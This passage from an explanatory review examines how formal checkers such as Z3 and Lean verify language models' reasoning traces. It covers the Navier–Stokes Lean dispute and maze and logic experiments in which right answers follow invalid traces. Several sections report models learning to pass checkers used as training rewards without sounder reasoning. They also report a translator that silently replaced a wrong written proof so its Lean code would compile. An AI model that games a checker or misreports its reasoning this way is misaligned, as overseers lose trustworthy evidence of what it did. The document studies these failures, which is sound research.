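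| Rewarded for answers and checked steps | 93.0% | 76.1% |

The researchers also had the model write complete proofs in Lean. These earned the full reward on only 13.8% of the hard questions, and the proofs that compiled usually consisted of one automatic command that had little to do with the written reasoning. Writing only the conclusion of each step in formal notation is much easier, because the prover then finds the proof.

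But the prover checks the records, not the prose, and the two can differ. Chen and colleagues note that a full reward doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, because the records may not cover all of it. The last column in the table therefore comes from a separate judge, the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found them right or slightly too strict. This is encouraging, but the sample is small.

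### The choice of formal language

A solver treats Rains → WetStreet and p1 → p2 alike, but the notation matters a great deal for a language model that has to write the formula. Beiser and Penz (2025), in *Making LLMs Reason?*, had models translate logic questions into two logic programming languages, with varying amounts of guidance in the prompt. Accuracy differed by up to 53.2 percentage points depending on the language and the guidance.

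*Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi, which compared three solvers and found that the quality of models' translations varied substantially between them. The models were translating questions rather than traces, but trace checkers face the same problem. A trace that fails in one formal language might therefore pass in another, with no change to its reasoning.

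The formal language can also change what follows from the premises. Suppose a question states that the mouse eats the tiger and mentions nothing else that it eats. Prolog, which SymDiag uses, by default treats a statement as false if it can't prove it, so it would follow that the mouse doesn't eat the rabbit. In SMT-LIB, the language that VeriCoT uses with Z3, the premises neither prove nor disprove this, so the step would be ungrounded. ProofWriter has separate sets of questions for each convention, and VeriCoT's test set draws on both. A checker that applies only one convention can misjudge a trace that correctly follows the other.

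### Checkers as training rewards

Researchers also use these checkers to improve the traces. When the model revised its traces after seeing which *VeriCoT* checks had failed, pass rates rose from 45.2% to 60.1% on ProofWriter, from 25.3% to 33.4% on BioASQ, and from 15.2% to 25.2% on SARA. Label accuracy changed by less than two points on each. Training Qwen2.5-7B to prefer passing traces to failing ones raised its pass rate by about four points, while its label accuracy fell by 0.3 points on BioASQ and rose by 0.7 on ProofWriter.

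The reasoning may have improved in ways that didn't affect the answers, or the model may have learned to write in a way that VeriCoT accepts, for example by deleting "might" from a trace. The pass rate can't distinguish between these explanations, because VeriCoT supplied both the training signal and the test.

Suppose, for example, that 40 of 100 traces are sound and all 40 pass, along with 6 of the 60 unsound ones. Then 87% of passing traces are sound. If training produces no more sound traces but teaches the model to write unsound ones that pass half the time, the pass rate rises from 46% to 70%, while the share of passing traces that are sound falls to 57%. A pass is then weaker evidence of soundness, even though the checker hasn't changed.

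The conclusion that a checker stops being an independent test once it serves as a training reward is an inference from this argument. None of these papers tests it directly, although two contain related evidence. Ali and colleagues, who use Z3 to reward steps, warn that a model can write valid steps that make no progress, such as restatements of what it has already established. They therefore reward a step only if it follows from the premises but not from the earlier steps alone. When they removed this reward, Qwen3-4B solved 61.4% of a set of logic puzzles instead of 73.7%, and its successful traces grew from 22 to 35 steps on average. A test of validity alone would have missed this change, because 98% of the steps that the solver could read in those traces were still valid, compared with 99% before.

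Hu and colleagues trained small models on traces that had passed LogicTrack's checks, including the mistakes and corrections made along the way. Llama-3.1-8B's label accuracy rose from 55.1% to 68.1%. They report that its steps improved too, but their measure counts verified steps only when the answer is right, so it rises when a model simply gets more answers right. Averaged over the eight datasets, the share of Llama's steps that failed verification rose slightly, from 41.7% to 43.2%. For Mistral-7B, another small open model, it rose from 37.9% to 46.3%.

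Rewarding checked steps can still produce better reasoning. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the share of questions with right answers and sound reasoning more than tripled, according to a judge that played no part in the reward. When Z3 confirms an entailment, the formula also still follows from the premises, regardless of how the model learned to write it. But a model can learn to exploit the translation between prose and formulas, and the judge's tolerance for doubtful premises. A fair test of a trained model would therefore need a different translator and judge, or people who read the traces.

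## When a formal proof and its written version differ

A translation error can make a sound step fail, as happened with VeriCoT, or make a faulty step pass. The second problem is harder to notice because people rarely investigate a check that succeeds. In autumn 2026, this second problem led to a public dispute about a famous mathematical proof.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down had been an open question for about 90 years and was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had proved that such a flow can break down. A fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time while its energy stays finite.

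OpenAI published the proof as both an English paper and a Lean formalization. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, then took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. Neither version records how the agents reasoned, since they exchanged 2.7 million messages in the process.

Lean accepted the formal proof, so the theorem is proved. The dispute is about whether that also shows the English argument to be correct. (A separate dispute, which Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, describes, is about whether OpenAI used a loophole in the prize rules.)

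### Two kinds of autoformalization

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that the word "autoformalization" covers two different tasks.

One task is to find a formal proof of a given theorem. The model receives a correct Lean statement of the theorem and an English proof to work from. It succeeds if Lean accepts its proof, with no gaps and no extra axioms.

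The other is to translate a whole text so that every definition, statement and argument keeps its meaning, which Bastounis and colleagues call "semantically faithful" translation. This is much harder, and Lean can't confirm that a model has done it.

A model usually translates an English argument into Lean in a loop. It drafts a proof, Lean checks it, and the model revises it until Lean accepts. Nothing in the loop compares the draft with the English argument. If that argument contains a real error, Lean will reject any accurate translation, so the model can get a proof accepted only by changing the argument.

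A formal proof can show that a theorem is true even if it differs from the model's written reasoning, but it can test whether that reasoning is valid only if it formalizes the written steps.

### A wrong proof that passed

Bastounis and colleagues show the problem with a piece of school algebra. The theorem is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. This is true, but they wrote a wrong proof of it and asked ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra Ultra, to write the argument in Lean with code that compiles. It returned a correct proof, with the right multiplicities for the roots:

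| Written proof | Problem | Corrected argument |
|---|---|---|
| The roots are −1, which counts twice, and 1, which counts once | It is the other way round | 1 counts twice and −1 counts once |
| So p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² | At x = 0, p(x) is 1 but the product is −1 | p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1) |
| Both factors are at least 0 when x ≥ −1 | x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1 | A square is never negative, and x + 1 ≥ 0 |
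| So p(x) ≥ 0 | True, but the lines above don't prove it | p(x) ≥ 0 |

No code could both compile and preserve this argument, so the request was impossible to satisfy in full. A person comparing the two versions would see the change, but an automated test that checks only whether the code compiles would count the wrong proof as valid. Translating each line as a separate claim would have exposed the error, since Lean can't prove an equation that fails at x = 0.

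In another example, the chatbot replaced a correct written proof with a different one in Lean. The theorem is that for a real symmetric matrix A, the diagonal entries of A² add up to at least 0. The written proof first changes the basis to make A diagonal, while the Lean proof uses the symmetry directly. For a 2×2 matrix with a and c on the diagonal and b in the other two places, the sum is a² + 2b² + c², which can't be negative. The Lean proof is also correct, but it doesn't check the change of basis, so Lean would have accepted the same code even if the written proof had a mistake there.

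The examples are each a single exchange with a chatbot, so they show that a translator can repair or replace an argument, but not how often it does so.

### The mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof

Bastounis and colleagues then compared two estimates in OpenAI's paper with the closest statements in its Lean code.

The first is in Lemma 8.6. It concerns a function F of two variables that repeats in both directions, and an operation N⁻¹ that undoes taking the derivative in one fixed direction. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest absolute value reached by G or any of its derivatives up to order r. For every m, the two versions state, with constants that don't depend on F:

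- Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The Lean version is weaker because it needs control of one more derivative of F. The difference comes from how each proof adds up an infinite series. Both split F into waves, each with a frequency k, which is a pair of whole numbers. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave at frequency k is no larger than a constant times (1 + |k|)^−(m+4). Applying N⁻¹ can multiply it by up to about 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives by up to about (1 + |k|)^m. That leaves

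(1 + |k|)^(1 + m − (m + 4)) = (1 + |k|)^−3.

In two dimensions, the sum over all frequencies is finite whenever the power is below −2, so a power of −3 is enough. The Lean proof uses a series with a power of −4, which requires the extra derivative.

This calculation also suggests that the paper's estimate is correct, given the bound on N⁻¹ from an earlier section. The mismatch means only that Lean checked a weaker claim, which was still strong enough for the formal proof of the final theorem.

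The other, more serious mismatch is in a lemma showing that two solutions of the equations must be identical, which the paper proves by showing that their difference w is zero. Both versions bound a term involving pressure near the edge of a large ball. The paper's bound depends only on the size of w in that region, while the Lean bound also depends on how quickly w changes from place to place. The paper's bound can't be derived from the Lean one. In one respect the Lean version is stronger, since it holds at every moment rather than almost every moment.

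The arguments also differ. The paper cites a published theorem about Riesz transforms, operations that help calculate pressure from velocity. The Lean proof needs only an easier case of that theorem. A mistake in the paper's derivation of its bound could go undetected, because Lean checked a different derivation of a different bound.

### What the mismatches say about the written proof

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the Lean code does not guarantee that the English proof is correct, and that mathematicians should review the paper as they would any other. Reed (2026), in *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift in Openai Navier-stokes Proof Error*, quotes Hansen as saying that the team calls the written proof neither wrong nor correct, and that both versions may well solve the problem. The phrase "proof error" in the headline is stronger than what Hansen said. Circelli complains that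 formalization "is trying to replace peer review".

When Reed wrote on 8 October, it was unclear whether OpenAI would revise the Lean version or defend it. A good defense could start from OpenAI's code repository, which describes its contents as formalizations of "the results presented in" the paper. If that means the main theorem, the description is accurate, and nobody promised that the two proofs would match line by line. A formal proof that uses a weaker lemma isn't defective, and an easier route to the same theorem is usually welcome. On this view, the English paper explains why the theorem holds, and a mistake in it would be a flaw only in the explanation.

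However, a lemma is also a result, and readers may reasonably assume that a formalization released with a paper covers the paper's lemmas. The written explanation matters too. Bastounis and colleagues point out that mathematicians value a proof for ideas they can use elsewhere, and that few people will look for those ideas in millions of lines of code. An incorrect written proof accompanied by a Lean certificate could mislead mathematicians about why the theorem is true.

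Other mathematicians have placed similarly limited trust in Lean certificates. The topic became more pressing in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, many with Lean code. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman accepts Lean-verified claims but compares this to trusting an authority. Friedman would claim to know a result only after studying the proof and being convinced by it.

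Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, found a more basic kind of mismatch in the same release. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the files stated the papers' main theorems, only that they were Lean code that goes with the papers.

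Even a formal statement that looks right can be wrong. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, although it would reject any attempted proof. Lean can't verify that a statement is the one its author meant, as lecture notes from MIT (2026) point out.

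Checking the statement alone can be a large job. The company Axiom has used AI to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked all of the important ones. According to Xena, the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. This is sensible, because a wrong definition in such an exact list would probably make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. But the success of the formal proof is evidence only that the statement is accurate, not that the proof follows the written one.

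### A theorem about ambiguity

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a general limit on translation, which they describe as showing that accurate autoformalization is harder than the halting problem. The halting problem is to determine whether a given computer program will ever stop, and no program can do this correctly for every program.

The theorem rests on an example of a hidden assumption. A textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which some equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the statement makes sense only if n exists.

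The equation 2x + 2y = n has a solution for n = 0 but none for n = 1, so n is 1 and r is ½. But the equation x + y = n always has a solution, namely x = n and y = 0. No number fits the definition, so r doesn't exist and an accurate translator should refuse to translate the remark.

Lean doesn't force a translator to check that a set of natural numbers is nonempty before taking its smallest member, because Lean's standard function for this returns 0 if the set is empty. A translator that uses this function gets n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean then accepts the proof of the identity, although the proof is about a number that the textbook never defined.

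To avoid this mistake in every case, a translator would have to decide whether n exists for any equation of this kind. Suppose it could consult an oracle that solves the halting problem. For each value of n, it could ask whether a program that searches for a solution, and stops when it finds one, would ever stop. If the answer is no, the equation has no solution for that value, so a smallest such number must exist. But if the answer is yes for every value, the translator will keep checking forever, so this method can't establish that n doesn't exist.

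That is the intuition, but the proof uses a known result that equations with nine unknowns can imitate any computer program. Deciding whether n exists then includes deciding whether a program runs forever on at least one input, which is harder than the halting problem. Bastounis and colleagues get even harder problems, with no upper limit, by adding more layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition.

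They say informally that accurate autoformalization is "harder than any computational problem". The precise claim is that it is harder than any problem a computer could solve by taking some fixed number of limits, where each limit is an endless sequence of better guesses. This claim applies only to a translator that always outputs either an accurate translation or a verdict that none is possible.

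The theorem has less bearing on practice than the summary suggests. It applies to an infinite family of equations as a whole, and doesn't rule out translating a particular sentence correctly. The case x + y = n, for example, takes one line of algebra. Similarly, programmers can prove that a particular program halts, even though the halting problem is undecidable.

A translator can also leave the question undecided by making the existence of n a separate claim and requiring a proof of it before going on. It would then get stuck on some good definitions, but it would never accept a bad one by wrongly assuming that n exists. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that a trustworthy translator must sometimes answer "I don't know."

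The difficulty in their example is also more mathematical than linguistic, since the textbook's words have one reading and the hard part is finding out whether the number exists. This problem can't arise in PrOntoQA, whose grammar gives every sentence a single formula and has no definitions of this kind. The theorem also doesn't explain the Navier–Stokes mismatches, because noticing that m + 4 has become m + 5 doesn't require solving an unsolvable problem. Those mismatches would be expected from a procedure that checks only whether Lean accepts the result.

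### When the translator repairs the trace under test

Experimenters who test reasoning want to find faulty steps. If the translator repairs one, the trace passes and the error disappears from the data.

Suppose one model writes 70 sound traces out of 100 and another writes 90. If the translator repairs half of the faulty ones, the models score 85 and 95. Both scores are too high, and the gap between them has halved. A more capable translator could raise both scores again without any change to the traces. Repairs are also likely to be most common where the correct step is obvious, so the test would tend to miss simple mistakes, which are often the most revealing.

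A translator is most likely to repair a faulty step when it sees the whole argument and can keep revising until the check succeeds. PrOntoQA's parser has no knowledge it could use to repair a step, so a false sentence stays false. VeriCoT translates each step before Z3 tests it and retries only if it has no formula, which removes the main reason to repair a step, but the premises it generates can still let a bad step pass. In SymDiag, some of the rise in the pass rate after auditing could come from repaired steps rather than corrected mistranslations, and the pass rate can't separate the two.

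### Safeguards

Comparator, a tool for checking Lean proofs, guards against some kinds of cheating, such as proving an easier theorem than the one set. According to the copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, it confirms that the submitted proof has the same theorem statement as the original challenge, including the definitions behind it, and uses only permitted axioms. The steps listed there compare one piece of Lean code with another, so they can't detect where the Lean proof differs from the English argument. In some challenges the model must also fill in a definition, and the documentation on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, requires an additional check for these, possibly by a person.

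Another option is to translate the Lean proof back into English and compare it with the original. In the algebra example, the translation would contain (x − 1)²(x + 1) where the written proof has (x − 1)(x + 1)², and an attentive reader would notice. Bastounis and colleagues object that someone must then check both that the new translation is accurate and that its argument matches the original, which is the same problem in reverse. They are right that this method gives no guarantee. It could still help detect changes, but they don't measure how many it would catch.

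Comparing two independent translations catches random errors better than it catches repairs. Two translators that misread a sentence will often misread it differently. But if both replace the false factorization with the correct one, they will both write (x − 1)²(x + 1), and their agreement would make the repair look like an accurate translation.

A model can also look for mismatches directly. GPT-6 Astra Ultra found both of the Navier–Stokes discrepancies in a little over three minutes each, and Bastounis and colleagues then checked the paper and the code by hand. This is impressive, especially since GPT-6 Astra had produced the Lean version. However, the model was told which lemma or bound to check and that there was concern the translation was wrong. The researchers don't report how often it raises false alarms or misses a real change, so we can't tell from this result how well it would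 do on a whole paper without such hints.

AI checks did badly in a larger project. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had used AI to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for accuracy. Lean users soon found serious problems. Meta's paper claimed that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalized, but a user who looked through them reported that none was accurate. These reports are forum comments quoted by Bastounis and colleagues and cover only parts of the library, but they show that a translation can pass both Lean and an AI judge and still be wrong.

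An experimenter could measure silent repair more directly by planting errors. They could take 200 correct written proofs, make one step in each false, and count how many the translator turns into code that Lean accepts, since each of these would be a missed error. The algebra example is a single test of this kind, and the translator failed it.

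## Correct answers after invalid traces in mazes and Lean proofs

Some researchers train models to write their traces in a formal notation, so that a program can check every line directly, without a translator that might repair errors. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues did this with mazes in *Beyond Semantics* (2026). Some of their models found a correct path after an invalid trace, and others did so after writing traces for a different maze. The researchers conclude that a trace doesn't need to mean anything to be useful.

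### Writing out a search

Each maze is a 30×30 grid of free cells and walls, with a start and a goal. The model first writes out an A* search, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. It then answers with a plan, which is a path through free cells from the start to the goal.

A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells it has explored. It gives each cell n a score

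f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) estimates the number left. The estimate here is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. The algorithm repeatedly takes the open cell with the lowest score, moves it to the closed list and adds its free neighbors to the open list. Once it closes the goal, it reads off the path.

The trace has one line for each change to the lists. In this made-up example, the start is (1, 3), the goal is (2, 5), and walls block every cell that the trace doesn't mention:

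| Trace | What happens |
|---|---|
| create 1 3 c0 c3 | The start goes on the open list, 0 steps from itself and an estimated 3 from the goal |
| close 1 3 c0 c3 | The search explores the start |
| create 1 4 c1 c2, create 2 3 c1 c2 | Its two free neighbors go on the open list |
| close 1 4 c1 c2 | The search explores one of them |
| create 2 4 c2 c1 | It finds a new cell |
| close 2 4 c2 c1 | It explores that cell |
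| create 2 5 c3 c0, close 2 5 c3 c0 | It finds and closes the goal |

The plan is then (1, 3), (1, 4), (2, 4), (2, 5).

A validator replays these lines on its own two lists. It rejects the trace if any line is malformed, refers to a wall, creates a cell that isn't next to the last closed one, closes a cell twice, or closes a cell that isn't on the open list. It also rejects a trace that never closes the goal or whose path differs from the plan. If the model left out "create 2 4 c2 c1", for example, the next line would close a cell that isn't on the open list, and the whole trace would fail even though a reader could easily fill the gap.

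The validator has no error for exploring cells out of order, so a trace that explores legal cells in a different order from A* should pass. A valid trace therefore records a legal search that finds the plan, but not necessarily the one A* would have made.

### Models trained on correct traces

Valmeekam and colleagues used the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, but started from random weights and cut the vocabulary to 944 tokens. They trained one model on 500,000 mazes made by Wilson's algorithm, which have no loops and so only one direct route between any two cells. They trained another on 500,000 Searchformer-style mazes, named after an earlier project that trained models on A* traces. These mazes have randomly placed walls and can contain loops. The tests used 1,000 mazes of each of five types.

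On new Wilson mazes, the Wilson model wrote a correct plan 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of those correct plans came after a valid trace. On its own type of maze, the Searchformer-style model wrote a correct plan 56.2% of the time, and 81.1% of those came after a valid trace.

Correct plans and valid traces appear strongly correlated in the paper's own figures, although the paper describes a "pronounced lack of correlation" between them. The Searchformer-style model's accuracy and the paper's count of errors together imply that the model produced a correct plan after about 97% of valid traces but only about 10% of invalid ones. The 97% is partly a result of the validator's design, because it fails any trace whose path differs from the plan. The 10% is more informative because it means that the plan was usually wrong when the search went wrong.

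The link weakened on harder mazes. For this test, a separate model learned from 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A* traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long:

| Length of the A* trace | Correct plans | Correct plans that followed a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 tokens | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000–3,500 (as in training) | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

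The last figure comes from only 81 correct plans, of which 42 followed a valid trace. Longer traces offer more chances for an error, as with the ScaleLogic traces. If each line takes five tokens and errors are independent, 87.9% validity at the training lengths implies about one error in 3,500 lines, and 51.8% on the longest mazes implies about one in 1,300. So the model became less reliable per line, but validity also fell partly because the traces were longer. These rates cover only traces that ended in a correct plan, which are probably the model's best.

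Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the model learned the style of the algorithm but not how it works. Their tests of trace length support this better than the validity figures do, because they show that what the model learned worked on familiar mazes but was not a general search procedure. The model was trained on Wilson mazes, and on those mazes the length of its traces had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the length of A*'s. On Searchformer-style mazes the correlation was 0.02. The researchers also tested the model on 100 grids with the start and goal in open space, where A* needs very little computation. The model solved five, and in many cases it kept writing until it reached its length limit.

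### Traces that belong to another maze

To test whether the content of a trace matters, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the traces in the training data. Each example kept its maze and correct plan but had a trace from a different maze. Models trained on this data never wrote a valid trace in the tests. Their traces typically began by exploring a cell other than the start, or went through walls.

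The table shows the percentage of correct plans. Kruskal and depth-first mazes have no loops. A drunkard's-walk maze is a cave carved by random steps.

| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, no traces | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
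| Searchformer-style, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer-style, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

Training on swapped traces raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 10.0% to 83.3%, slightly more than training on correct traces did. The gap was much larger on drunkard's-walk mazes, which neither model had trained on, with 95.4% accuracy for swapped traces and 62.1% for correct ones. The paper presents this as better generalization, but the gap was just as large on the Searchformer-style mazes that both models had trained on. When the researchers repeated the training from different random weights, the gap on drunkard's-walk mazes narrowed, with accuracies of 87.8% and 66.3%.

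Training on irrelevant traces may have worked better because they are easier to write. The first error was a malformed line in 31.1% of outputs from the Searchformer-style model trained on correct traces, but in only 4.5% of outputs from the one trained on swapped traces. That 27-percentage-point gap is larger than the 17-point gap in their average accuracy. To write a correct trace, a model has to follow the maze through hundreds of lines and can make mistakes along the way, while a swapped trace only has to look like a search. The paper doesn't report how often malformed traces ended in correct plans, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

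Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models with only some of the traces swapped. Plan accuracy first fell as the share of swapped traces grew, then recovered to match or exceed that of the model trained on correct traces. They infer that models need consistent traces more than meaningful ones. But in the model trained on an equal mix of correct and swapped traces, 81.2% of the correct plans followed valid traces. If this model wrote valid and invalid traces about equally often, as in its training data, then the valid ones led to correct plans far more often, but the paper doesn't report how often it wrote each kind.

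### Reinforcement learning on mazes

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models further by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct plans regardless of their traces. The Wilson model's accuracy on Wilson mazes rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, while the share of its correct plans with valid traces barely changed, from 97.1% to 98.2%. The Wilson model trained on swapped traces improved from 83.3% to 99.5% and still produced no valid traces.

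The Searchformer-style model trained on correct traces changed much more. On Wilson mazes, its accuracy rose from 40.8% to 63.7%, while trace validity among its correct plans fell from 89.0% to 52.1%. On its own type of maze, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1% and validity fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Averaging the paper's figures over all five types of maze shows where the new correct plans came from:

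| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plan after a valid trace | 39% | 32% |
| Correct plan after an invalid trace | 6% | 36% |
| Wrong plan | 55% | 32% |

The whole improvement came from correct plans that followed invalid traces. The share of invalid traces followed by a correct plan rose from about 10% before this training to about 53% after it. So the training made the plans much less dependent on a valid trace, as well as making the traces worse.

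Some of the invalid traces may still describe a sensible search. After training, the most common first error was closing a cell that wasn't on the open list, which rose from 18.0% to 40.2% of outputs. The model might have been searching the wrong part of the maze, or it might have learned to leave out unnecessary "create" lines. PrOntoQA's checker would treat the first case as an error and the second as a skipped line, but the maze validator rejects both. The paper counts only the first error in each trace, so its figures don't show how often each case occurred.

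Rewarding answers alone doesn't always lower trace validity. It didn't for the Wilson model, and most assertions in ScaleLogic's traces were still true after similar training. Among models first trained on partly swapped data, validity on Wilson mazes rose from 84.9% to 91.9% when a quarter of the traces had been swapped, but fell from 30.3% to 13.2% when three-quarters had. The effect on validity seems to depend on what the model had already learned to write.

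### Replaying Lean proofs

*Boule or Baguette?* studies the same question with logic instead of mazes. Its dataset, PITA, contains over 23 million statements of propositional logic, and the model has to decide whether each is true, meaning that it holds for all values of its variables. The trace is a proof search in Lean that alternates between tactics (commands to Lean) and states (what remains to be proved). If a branch fails, a "backtrack" line returns to an earlier state. The trace ends in "success" for a true statement or "failure" for a false one.

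PITA has four parts. FULL allows "and", "or" and "if … then", while IMPLY allows only "if … then". In OR, the model has to determine whether a given variable occurs in a long list joined by "or". PHP is based on the pigeonhole principle, which is that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least one hole contains two or more pigeons. Proofs in PHP can be extremely long.

The researchers trained a copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model for programming, on each part. They then replayed in Lean 100 of each copy's traces for statements with longer proofs than those in training. A trace is "executable" if Lean accepts every tactic and the states match Lean's, including in branches the model later abandoned. A trace is a "valid proof" if its final branch proves the statement, even if the abandoned branches contain errors.

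| Part | Right labels | Executable traces | Valid proofs | "Success" labels with a valid proof | Right labels with a supporting executable trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FULL | 86% | 76% | 19% | 19 of 29 | 83.7% |
| IMPLY | 59% | 40% | 1% | 1 of 37 | 39.0% |
| OR | 95% | 86% | 32% | 32 of 32 | 90.5% |
| PHP | 48% | 37% | 0% | 0 of 15 | 62.5% |

Overall, 288 of the 400 labels were right, but 77 of those had no executable trace to support them. The counts in the valid proofs column are low partly because only 82 of the 400 statements were true, and false statements have no proofs. The models proved 52 of the 82. Eight of these proofs differed from the gold trace, so the models weren't limited to reproducing the expected text.

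IMPLY stands out because only one of the model's 37 claims of success had a valid proof. Its training statements were 99% true, so the model had seen very few failed searches, whereas only about 14% of its longer statements were true. This imbalance may have contributed as much to the poor result as the length of the proofs did.

The PHP traces are hard to interpret for a different reason. None contained a valid proof, so all 30 correct labels with a supporting trace were "failure". Lean can confirm that each step of a failed search was legal, but not that the search tried every option, so a model could stop early, answer "failure" and still pass the replay. About 87% of the longer PHP statements are false, so that answer would usually be right.

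Executability is also a strict standard. On average, PHP traces went 82% of the way before their first error, yet only 37% were executable. One of the 82 gold traces for true statements failed even though its final proof was sound, because it contained a bad step in a branch that the search later abandoned.

A further experiment tested whether writing the trace helps models that have already learned from proofs. The researchers took models trained on proofs and, for the rest of training, taught one copy of each to answer immediately while the other continued to write traces. The trace writers had higher median accuracy on FULL (82% against 69%) and on IMPLY (57% against 30%), so writing the trace seems to help beyond what the models learned from proofs. But it can also keep a model from answering, as with the malformed maze traces, because the model never finishes a long derivation. In the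 main experiment on PHP, 7B models that wrote traces failed to reach any label about half the time.

### The argument that meaning is not what helps

Some of the maze researchers develop their view further in a position paper. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people should stop treating traces as a model's thoughts. They suggest, as a speculation, that a trace is a kind of addition to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some extra text A with

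P(correct answer | T + A) > P(correct answer | T),

and training teaches the model to produce such text for itself. Nothing in this requires A to make sense to a reader. They don't claim that traces never have meaning. Their point is that any meaning may be an accident of the training data, so nobody should rely on it when deciding whether to trust an answer.

They also cite question-answering experiments in which models trained on incorrect traces did better than models trained on correct ones, and Dualformer, a system trained on A* traces with steps removed. Dualformer is weaker evidence than swapping traces, because a trace with missing steps still describes the right maze.

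The argument is strong for the small models trained on swapped traces. Writing a trace raised their accuracy on Wilson mazes from 10% to 83%, but their training didn't teach them to write about the maze they were given, so the trace can't have helped by describing a search of that maze.

But these models had never read anything except mazes. A "close" line meant only what the training data made it mean, and swapping removed its connection to the maze. Most language models learn first from ordinary text, where the steps of an argument usually do bear on its conclusion. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a larger model that had already been trained on such text, with A* traces written as English sentences. The percentages of correct plans were:

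| Fine-tuned on | Wilson | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

The paper presents this as preliminary support for its main finding because training on swapped traces greatly improved on the original model, which solved 1.3% of Wilson mazes. But the original model had no training on this task. Compared with training on plans alone, swapped traces gave no benefit on any of these mazes, while correct traces raised accuracy on depth-first mazes by 21 points. On Wilson and depth-first mazes, whenever the model trained on correct traces wrote a correct plan, the trace before it was also valid. Correct traces did worse than plans alone on drunkard's-walk mazes, but on balance the Qwen3-8B results count against the claim that the meaning of traces doesn't help.

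A later experiment on arithmetic points the same way. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, whose team includes two of the maze researchers, trained small models from scratch on synthetic school maths problems. A program could check every step against the quantities that the problem required. Training problems needed up to 15 operations, and a model that always answered zero would score about 15%. The table shows the percentage of right answers:

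| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 |

Swapped traces were slightly worse than no traces. The 81.7% comes mostly from short problems that the models could solve without a trace. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that mazes differ because an unfamiliar maze only changes the layout of the same grid, while a harder arithmetic problem needs more calculations in sequence, possibly more than fit in a single forward pass. They conclude that the meaning of traces matters for generalization, although a useful trace doesn't have to be a correct derivation.

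A strict standard can be misleading. None of the scrambled traces passed the checker, but at 15 operations the model with scrambled traces scored three times as high as the model without traces. Most of each trace was still readable. A trace validity of 0% can therefore mean that the traces have nothing to do with the problem or that they are mostly sound.

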